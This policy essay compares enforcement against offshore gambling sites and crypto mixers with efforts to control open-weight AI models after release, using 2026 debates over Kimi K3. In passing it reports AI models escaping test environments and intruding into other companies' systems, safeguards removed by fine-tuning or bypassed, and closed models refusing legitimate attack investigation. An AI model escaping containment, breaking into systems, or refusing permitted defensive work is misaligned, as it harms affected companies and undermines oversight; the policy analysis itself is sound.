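# What enforcement against offshore gambling and crypto mixers teaches about controlling open-weight AI models

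## What offshore gambling sites, crypto mixers and open model weights need in order to work

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, run and alter. Governments have little experience of controlling such models after release. They have much more experience with offshore gambling sites and cryptocurrency mixers, which are also hard for their courts to reach. Offshore gambling sites take bets from people in countries where the sites hold no licence. Mixers pool many users' coins to make payments hard to trace, and some are programs that nobody operates. Over roughly two decades, governments have acted against one or the other by blocking payments and websites, imposing sanctions and prosecuting people.

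Most of these measures work by taking away something the target needs. Blocking card payments hurts a casino that depends on them but has little effect on a program with no bank account. How much of this experience applies to model weights therefore depends on what the weights still need after their release.

### Offshore gambling sites

An offshore casino looks much like a licensed one to a player. She opens an account and deposits money by card, bank transfer, e-wallet, voucher or cryptocurrency. The operator credits her with a balance, which rises and falls as she bets. The balance is an entry in the operator's database, and money changes hands only when she deposits or withdraws.

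That arrangement requires a lot of trust from players. Investigate Europe's *European gambling group linked to unlicensed online casinos in the UK* describes a player who withdrew about £6,000 but, when she asked for the rest, faced repeated delays and identity checks that the site had not required before. She gave up waiting, gambled the remaining winnings and lost them. Players on offshore sites have little to rely on beyond the operator's wish to keep its reputation, whereas on a licensed site they could complain to their home regulator.

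National bans generally target the business that offers the games. Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 forbids anyone to offer or advertise online roulette, poker or slot machines to people in the country, but *Considering Online Casino Risks* points out that Australians can easily get round the ban and reach foreign sites. The business itself may be hard to locate. According to a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) account summarised in SoloAzar's *Illegal betting becomes a global organized crime economy*, a typical operator is a company registered where oversight is light, with servers in other countries, support and marketing staff in several more, and money passing through foreign banks, payment intermediaries and cryptocurrency wallets.

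Setting up an offshore gambling site takes little skill. VOA reports on "white-labelling", in which a provider sells all the software and services for a gambling site and the buyer can open it within weeks. An investigation covered by the Curaçao Chronicle lists the suppliers that let unlicensed sites grow quickly: game software makers, payment processors, hosting companies, and affiliate marketers, who send players to a site for a commission.

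Offshore gambling sites depend most on payment processors, because players mostly hold conventional currency in ordinary banks. Operators often put other companies between themselves and the bank. According to Investigate Europe's *Payment firms handled millions for companies linked to unlicensed gambling network*, two Cypriot shell companies spent years handling players' deposits for a group of unlicensed casinos. Both shell companies went bankrupt in 2024, after Austrian judges ruled that they were operating websites without the necessary licences. Cryptocurrency has reduced the dependence on banks but not ended it. SBC News' *UN advises coordinated efforts against illegal gambling in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports UNODC's finding that the payment infrastructure of illegal online gambling is still deeply embedded in the formal financial system. According to the Council of Europe, prepaid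 cards, vouchers and e-wallets can also carry betting money with limited transparency, depending on how carefully the provider checks its customers.

A gambling site that ignores the licensing laws of its customers' countries can still use a licence from elsewhere to get suppliers. The industry has long favoured Curaçao, a Caribbean island whose licence gives no right to take bets in Britain or Australia. The Curaçao Chronicle reports that the licence lets an operator sign contracts with payment processors and game providers, while local trust offices, firms that front for a company on the island, keep the owners' names hidden. It gives the example of a Curaçao-licensed site that reportedly took American customers' bets by Mastercard.

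Licensing islands differ in how permissive they are. The Isle of Man grants online gambling licences only to firms that set up a local company, appoint a local official or operations manager and put player protections in place, according to Isle of Man GSC's *Online gambling typology 2025* (2025). Curaçao's law required online casinos to verify who their players were. When prosecutors there settled with casinos that had not done so, the Curaçao Public Prosecutor's Office's *Public prosecutor reaches settlement with online casinos* described the case as the first in which anyone had held the island's online gambling business to account under that law.

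### Mixers, with and without an operator

Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other cryptocurrencies run on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Anyone can look up every payment ever made between two addresses, which work somewhat like account numbers. The ledger doesn't name the owners, but anyone who learns who owns an address can see every payment that person has made or received with it. Mixers are designed to make those payments hard to trace.

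In a custodial mixer, a person or company does the mixing. The customer sends coins to the operator's address and gives a new address for the payout. The operator pools her coins with other people's, waits a few hours or days, and then pays her the same amount, minus a fee, from other people's coins. The ledger shows the deposits and payouts, but only the operator knows which deposit matches which payout. The customer therefore has to trust a stranger not to steal her coins or keep records. Police can arrest the operator and seize the server.

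Tornado Cash, which appeared in 2019, does the same job without such a stranger. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. It is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that sit on a blockchain and run whenever a user sends them a transaction. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains that each contract holds a pool that accepts deposits of exactly one size. On Ethereum the sizes are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency).

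Her computer first generates a random secret, the "note", and uses it to calculate a commitment, a number from which the secret is practically impossible to recover. She sends the contract 1 ETH and the commitment, which the contract adds to its public list of deposits. The secret never leaves her computer. Days or months later, she produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list without revealing which one. The proof also yields a serial number that marks the note as spent, so she cannot use it twice. If the proof is valid, the contract pays 1 ETH to the address she has named.

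Every Ethereum transaction costs a fee, and a new address has no ether to pay it. If the user sent ether there from an old address, she would recreate the link she is trying to break. Instead, she can send the proof privately to a relayer, who submits it, pays the network fee and keeps a small cut, so that of 1 ETH perhaps 0.98 arrives. The relayer sees only the proof and cannot tell which deposit it corresponds to.

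The fixed deposit sizes are essential. If one person put in 7.31 ETH and 7.31 ETH came out a week later, the matching amounts would reveal the connection despite any cryptography. When every deposit is identical, an observer can only guess, and the odds of guessing right depend on how many deposits are in the pool. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), notes that a lone depositor has no privacy, because any withdrawal must be his, while with 1,000 depositors of 1 ETH each, the chance that a given withdrawal belongs to a particular one of them is one in a thousand.

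Cristodaro and colleagues counted 66,211 deposits into the 1 ETH pool on Ethereum and 63,267 withdrawals from it up to June 2025, which leaves 2,944 deposits inside. The 100 ETH pool held 1,294. These figures overstate the privacy the pools offer, since one person can own many of the deposits, and people who withdraw within minutes or reuse an old address make their deposits and withdrawals easy to link. Even so, a pool becomes a little less useful to its remaining users each time someone leaves.

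The developers made the contracts unchangeable in 2020 and published the code for the front end, the ordinary website through which most people used them. From then on, Brownworth and colleagues write, not even the creators could interfere with the contracts without a change to Ethereum itself.

### Model weights

To run a language model, a program converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training is the expensive process of finding good values for the weights, which are then saved as a file. For an open-weight model, both this file and the programs that can run it are free to download, and users can run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer.

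Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 there on 27 July 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) found in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were already renting out access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. This is legal because the model's licence permits use, modification and redistribution, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. However, businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months.

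People who have the weights can also change them. One common change is compression. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, for example, is a third party's version of K3 that keeps about 2.5 bits per weight. Another common change is fine-tuning, a much shorter period of additional training on examples the new owner chooses, which can specialise a model or stop it from refusing harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, and that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. A published model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

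#### Size, download time and hardware

How easily weights spread depends partly on how big they are. The arithmetic is short. Multiply the number of weights (also called parameters) by the bits each one takes up, and divide by eight to get bytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

That is 11.2 trillion bits. A fast home fibre line, at 1 gigabit per second, carries them in 11,200 seconds, or a little over three hours. An 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision is 4 gigabytes and takes 32 seconds.

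K3's actual release is somewhat larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the official description of the model, gives the format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight plus a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, some parts of the model are not compressed, including the attention layers and the component that handles images. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists the uncompressed layers at 16 bits. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes, which fits on a single 2-terabyte drive and takes just under three and a half hours to download at 1 gigabit per second.

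| | An 8-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size at exactly 4 bits per weight | 4 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | 32 seconds | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Size in the usual or actual release format | 16 GB (16 bits per weight) | 1.56 TB (mostly MXFP4) |
| Download of that release | about 2 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Hardware to run the 4-bit version | a laptop, or a gaming graphics card with 8 GB of memory | 8 NVIDIA B300 chips, or 16 B200 chips |

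K3 is easy to store but hard to run. The model divides most of its weights among 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, which reduces computation. But the next token may need a different 16, so the whole file normally has to sit in the AI chips' fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, lists eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X as the easiest set-up, and notes that the model barely fits on one B300 machine. With the earlier B200, it takes sixteen chips, because eight have at most about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the size of the file. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips, but that is for serving many customers efficiently.

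Few people own such machines, but anyone with a payment card can rent one. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* gives a price of about $72 an hour, or some $1,700 a day. The newest chips don't seem to be necessary, since Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of NVIDIA's older H100s for $64 an hour. The 2.5-bit version would shrink the file to around 900 gigabytes, probably with some loss of quality. An 8-billion-parameter model will run on a laptop with no internet connection, but it is far less capable, so the models that are easiest to spread are not, for now, the ones that worry governments most.

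### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest models remain closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and sell access. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind them in cyber abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software and breaking into networks. In its internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

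The estimate comes from matching each open model with the closed model that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. The four-month figure is based on 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from that February. The seven-month figure is based on longer tests in which a model has to attack a simulated company network by itself. In one of them, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it draws no conclusion about abilities other than cyber.

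The figure has remained reasonably accurate since. K3 came out days later. In a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

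In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, calling it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and held it back from general release. Five months later Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in that comparison, but Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag for GLM-5.3 that is, if anything, slightly longer than Anthropic's account implies. Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports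 that the two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If the lag stays where it is, open models will do the same around the middle of 2027.

### What each needs after launch

A gambling site depends on daily deposits. If banks and card companies refuse to process them, it takes in little money that day. Players drift away or run out of funds, so the site also needs a steady supply of visitors, a web address they can reach and affiliates who send them there. Players must also believe that it will pay out. A site can lose any one of these and recover, for example by finding a new payment firm or web address, but it has to keep doing so for as long as it operates.

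A custodial mixer stops working when its operator stops running it. Tornado Cash's contracts can run for as long as Ethereum does, but Ethereum relies on specialised firms called block builders to choose which transactions go into each new block. Brownworth and colleagues found that twelve of these firms had built about 79% of the blocks in their sample. The contracts also need many depositors to be useful, because with only one they would still run but wouldn't hide anything.

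A downloaded weight file needs storage and computing power. It doesn't depend on customers' trust, and it works as well for one user as for a million, so scaring off other users doesn't affect anyone who keeps using it. Even the most resilient mixer works less well as users leave, so a fall in a mixer's traffic should give less reassurance about controlling open-weight models.

Enforcers tend to look for a *chokepoint*, an intermediary or small group of intermediaries that most users must go through and that the law can reach. Card networks and banks are chokepoints for gambling. Curaçao's licensing office is not one for Britain or Australia, because their courts cannot give it orders. Most users get open weights from a handful of file hosts, which are a chokepoint until the model is downloaded. After that, a small model has no chokepoint, but a model as large as K3 still needs data-centre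 hardware, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company.

Open model weights have one continuing need, which is a supply of new releases. A downloaded model keeps working, but it falls behind newer ones. The best open model of June 2026 was clearly inferior by September. Staying within a few months of the closed models depends on new releases from a small number of companies that have so far chosen to keep publishing.

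## Three views on controlling weights after release

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model scored near the top of benchmarks and cost far less than its rivals. Within days, US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and American technology companies were organising to prevent them.

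People disagreed about what a government can still do once weights are public. Some thought pressure on file hosts and cloud companies would be enough. Others thought nobody can recall the copies, so a ban burdens only the people who obey it. A third group wanted governments to act before release, by testing models or controlling the chips needed to train them.

### The US debate from July to November 2026

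Officials had considered such restrictions before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at the models. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered warning about them. The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those colleagues had left by the time K3 appeared.

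In public, the administration complained less about K3's openness than about how Moonshot had built it. Officials accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration supported open weights in general but considered covert, large-scale distillation theft, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the Entity List, and noted that Beijing was apparently considering export limits of its own.

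On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted by Microsoft, urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI and Google were among them, although both mainly sell closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement on 27 July. Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face that same day, after Washington had already been arguing about them for eleven days.

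At a meeting on 4 August, the White House showed companies its framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which President Trump had ordered in June. Taking part is voluntary, and the review lasts 30 days. According to people briefed on the framework, it covers only closed models, and its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders know these terms only from such accounts. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same meeting said they might add open models later.

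Including them would not have settled the dispute over K3, because the framework relies on developers who want to stay on good terms with the US government. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Restrictions on those models were still under negotiation elsewhere.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was working on narrower measures. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defense bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies, and any models substantially derived from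 them, out of the Defense Department. Neither bill had become law by then.

In November the Commerce Department targeted the supply of computing power instead, with a rule on sales of AI chips to data centres abroad. Industry was still lobbying in December, when the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). American companies could therefore still download K3 and build products on it, but they had reason to wonder whether they could sell those products to the government.

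### Pressure on intermediaries

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that American law can reach enough of the businesses that people rely on to get and run a model. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test open-weight models as it tests closed ones and to ban those that fail, but he calls banning the whole category "a terrible idea".

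He bases his case for testing on recent accidents. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt it from the same scrutiny. K3 also escaped from its test environment, according to security researchers, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

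People often object that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. He is right, but the host of a closed model can still close an abusive customer's account. The objection to his proposal is weaker if the tests also cover modified versions, because a model that becomes dangerous after a few minutes' work could then fail.

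MacCarthy argues that a government can enforce a ban because people who want a banned model would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. "Those services can be reached by a US ban," he writes. He quotes an objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He points out that governments ban guns anyway, and that they ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

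He accepts that some copies would survive a ban. But the ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them "as unattractive (if not unavailable)" as stolen credit cards and other goods sold on the dark web. By that standard, a ban succeeds if most people stop using the model.

This would probably hinder users of a banned model more than you would expect from the phrase "shared globally in minutes". K3's users get a lot of help from the companies that rent out access to it and the people who publish compressed versions and instructions. Much of that help would disappear if offering it became a crime. Someone who already had the file would still have to rent data-centre chips from a company that might ask questions.

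A takedown by a file host, however, achieves less the longer a model has been public, because people who already have the file can pass it on. Cloud companies stay useful to enforcers for as long as people need their hardware to run the model.

MacCarthy's comparison with the dark web also overlooks the fact that a buyer of weights needs to find a seller only once. Buyers of stolen card numbers and drugs must keep returning to a market that police can watch, because the numbers stop working and the drugs run out.

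A more serious difficulty is that the remaining users would include people intent on harm. MacCarthy illustrates the stakes with a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. Keeping hospitals and software firms from using that model would not stop the kind of person Yoon was imitating. A ban might still deter casual or unskilled attackers, but MacCarthy doesn't estimate how many attackers are casual.

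He acknowledges that US law cannot easily reach data centres, AI companies and customers abroad, and he thinks the remedy is international cooperation, above all with China. He argues that the US would have more bargaining power if every developer had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market.

Governments can also press intermediaries with milder measures than the ban MacCarthy proposes. The executive order the White House considered in 2025 would have made hosting a Chinese model legally risky without forbidding it, and many hosts would probably have stopped. The bills in Congress would use government purchasing, and Zhou expects that even without a general ban, companies that sell to the government may use Chinese models less. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, which is friendly to open models, also advises policymakers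 to focus on the firms that provide access to the models and to give up export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The industry letter agrees with critics that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but it concludes that prohibition is the wrong response. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and simulate attacks. This argument is stronger if Peng is right about who obeys a ban, because a ban would then mainly deprive defenders of these models.

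The letter's signatories add that closed models are not inherently safe. Intruders can breach them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies control all the most capable models, a failure at one affects everyone who depends on it. Open models let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. The signatories object to "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones, and ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

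An incident that same July supports the claim about defenders. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then used a compressed version of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which helped them work out how the intrusion had occurred.

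That is one case, and badly tuned safeguards were part of the problem. Anthropic could give verified investigators a less restricted model, but they would then need the company's approval in the middle of an emergency, whereas Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone.

Brookings argues against banning Chinese models mainly on economic grounds. It says punitive US tariffs on Chinese electric cars amounted to a ban that left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. A ban on Chinese AI models could do the same and invite retaliation. The analogy is a reasonable argument against protectionism but has little bearing on safety, since buying a Chinese car does not enable someone to attack a computer network. Brookings also dismisses the alleged national security threats as having little or no supporting evidence. That was too strong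 even in August, because British and American government testers had by then seen K3 complete a simulated attack on a company network.

Two legal commentaries come closer to addressing the problem of recalling released weights. An article in Just Security described export controls on open models as an attempt to partially limit access to public information, and said they would probably be porous and ineffective. The Biden administration's controls on exporting weights had applied only to closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but expects that restrictions would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors and might favour large AI companies.

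#### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

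Companies that obeyed the law sold weaker products overseas. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the US and 40-bit keys in its export version. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle machines at research institutes. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many for anyone to search. Criminals and foreign governments could get PGP for free, while ordinary customers abroad got a browser with breakable encryption. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

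This is the best historical support for the view that bans burden the law-abiding, but it also partly supports MacCarthy. For most of the decade, most people outside the United States used weak encryption because it came with the browser and few looked for anything better. Whether the controls failed depends on the government's aim. They gave it some help in reading large amounts of ordinary traffic, but did almost nothing to keep strong encryption from its most capable enemies.

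Weights differ from PGP in ways that help enforcers. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any home computer, while K3 needs a data centre. An old copy of PGP also kept protecting email for years, whereas an old model soon falls behind newer ones. The legal position is less certain. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections either way.

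#### Who signed the letter

Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run models on their own or rented hardware. Zhou notes that the company has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the four companies MacCarthy names as possible points of enforcement, all signed the letter. They earn money from hosting models or renting out computers, and they would have to enforce a ban.

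OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI publishes an open model and told Axios that it favours openness within a national framework, but did not explain how that would work. The letter is vague enough that a company could sign it and still support fairly strict rules.

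Some people who stress the value of open models would rather compete with Chinese models than suppress them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Gambling regulators call a similar approach *channelling*, which means drawing customers away from unlicensed sites by offering a lawful, supervised alternative. Safer models could attract businesses that choose K3 because it is cheap, but not anyone who wants a model because it has no safeguards.

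### Control before release or through hardware

Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories that a ban would restrict the wrong people. In his Anthropic statement, he writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. Open models with dangerous abilities worry him more than closed ones, because their developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he expects few of those who would misuse them to be legitimate American businesses, so stopping those businesses from using Chinese models would only protect US AI companies from competition.

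Unlike the signatories, he concludes that if nobody can withdraw weights, someone should find out how dangerous a model is before its developer publishes it. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

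Amodei also disputes the letter's claim about defenders. He worries that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Broad access would then help attackers more than defenders. He says tests should settle this question. Tests could measure what a model can do, but defenders' ability to keep up also depends on vaccine factories and hospitals, which model tests don't cover.

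Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen when a model fails a test. For an American developer, the obvious answer is a law against publishing the model. For a developer in Beijing, a test achieves little unless the Chinese government enforces the result or the developer needs something that the United States controls. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological attacks threaten China too.

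#### Chips and distillation

His other two proposals aim to limit the supply of new models. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. His main reason is military, since he fears that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain permanent dominance. He adds that fewer chips would make it harder to train models outside the reach of US law, including open ones. He also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the best American models with fewer chips than they would otherwise need.

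K3 suggests that companies can evade the existing chip controls. A White House official said that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build it (Stan, 2026, *White House*), though Nvidia's chief executive at the time disagreed. Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy, a gap that the Commerce Department's November rule addresses. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The congressional Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as a way to stop Chinese AI firms from using American chips remotely (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

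Chip controls could slow the arrival of better open models, but they would do little about those already in circulation. Training a model like K3 takes a very large number of chips for months, and both the purchase and the electricity bill are hard to hide. Someone running the finished model can rent a few chips for an afternoon.

Closed developers can act against distillation themselves. Zhou describes measures that Anthropic announced in October, including limits on what users can extract, a system for detecting bulk collection, and bans on tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic reported that these measures cut how much of its models' recorded reasoning users could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Only future releases will show whether this makes Chinese models less capable. Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar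 defences.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this programme. Its revenue depends on closed models, and measures against distillation and Chinese chip purchases would hold back companies that undercut its prices. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei's rejection of bans is evidence against the simplest version of that charge, because a ban would have helped Anthropic directly. Mandatory tests would probably still cost small developers proportionally more than large ones, by an amount that depends on where the government set the exemption.

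#### A hosted model that the government did switch off

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) also starts from the premise that control over weights is lost once they are published. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". His first example is a case in which the government had a very good chokepoint.

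On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The department cited a possible way round the models' cyber safeguards, according to Lawfare, which describes the directive as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. It could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer.

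Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. An identical letter to Zhipu would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

The June directive also shows how crude control over a hosted model can be, since Anthropic's American customers lost access along with the foreign ones. But the shutdown was reversible, and Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face's investigators tried to use it. A government that acts too hastily against a hosted model can reverse its decision a few weeks later. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model it released too early, but it can't withdraw weights once it has published them.

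#### Staged release

Staged release is meant to keep that option open for longer. The developer first gives access to a small group, or offers the model only as a hosted service, and publishes the weights if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. By August, two Brown University graduates had trained and published their own copy of the largest version. Staged release gives people time to study a model only until someone else publishes an equivalent one.

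Moonshot also released K3 in stages, whether or not it meant them as a safety measure. The British and American testing institutes published their assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July, four days before the weights appeared on Hugging Face. A week was enough for outsiders to produce at least a rough safety test. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, even if the results had been worse.

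The White House framework already includes most of the steps needed for staged release, such as a 30-day review and early access for "trusted partners". It applies them to closed models, which developers can still withdraw after release, but exempts open-weight models, for which review before release matters most. A practical reason for the exemption is that the most capable open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer, but this reason does not apply to Meta or Reflection AI.

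MacCarthy also wants models tested before release, so he and Amodei are closer to each other on testing than to the letter's signatories. They disagree about models that are already public. MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous one would be worth enforcing, while Amodei thinks that keeping it from American businesses would not stop the people a ban most needs to stop.

### The questions of fact

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The answer depends largely on four factual questions, and governments' experience with gambling sites and mixers offers evidence on each.

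1. Do people who use a released model still need a continuing service from someone else? If they do, MacCarthy's intermediaries can refuse to provide it. K3's users mostly do, and the owners of small models do not. The answer may change as hardware improves and as developers fit more ability into smaller models.

2. Is partial suppression worth having? With gambling, harm grows roughly with the number of players, so a measure that drives away half of them does a lot of good. A model that could help start a pandemic might do nearly all of its harm through one user. Cyberattacks probably fall somewhere in between, because many of the people who commit them are not very skilled and give up when a tool becomes awkward to obtain. It also matters who stops. If a ban mostly removes defenders, as the letter's signatories fear, it could leave everyone worse off.

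3. Can governments deter the people who create and publish these tools? Testing and staged release depend on developers who either agree to wait or fear the consequences of not waiting. There are few such developers at the frontier, and they are companies with offices, staff and investors, which should make them easier to frighten than an anonymous programmer. But the most important ones are in China, and thousands of individuals can modify a model and upload it again once it is out.

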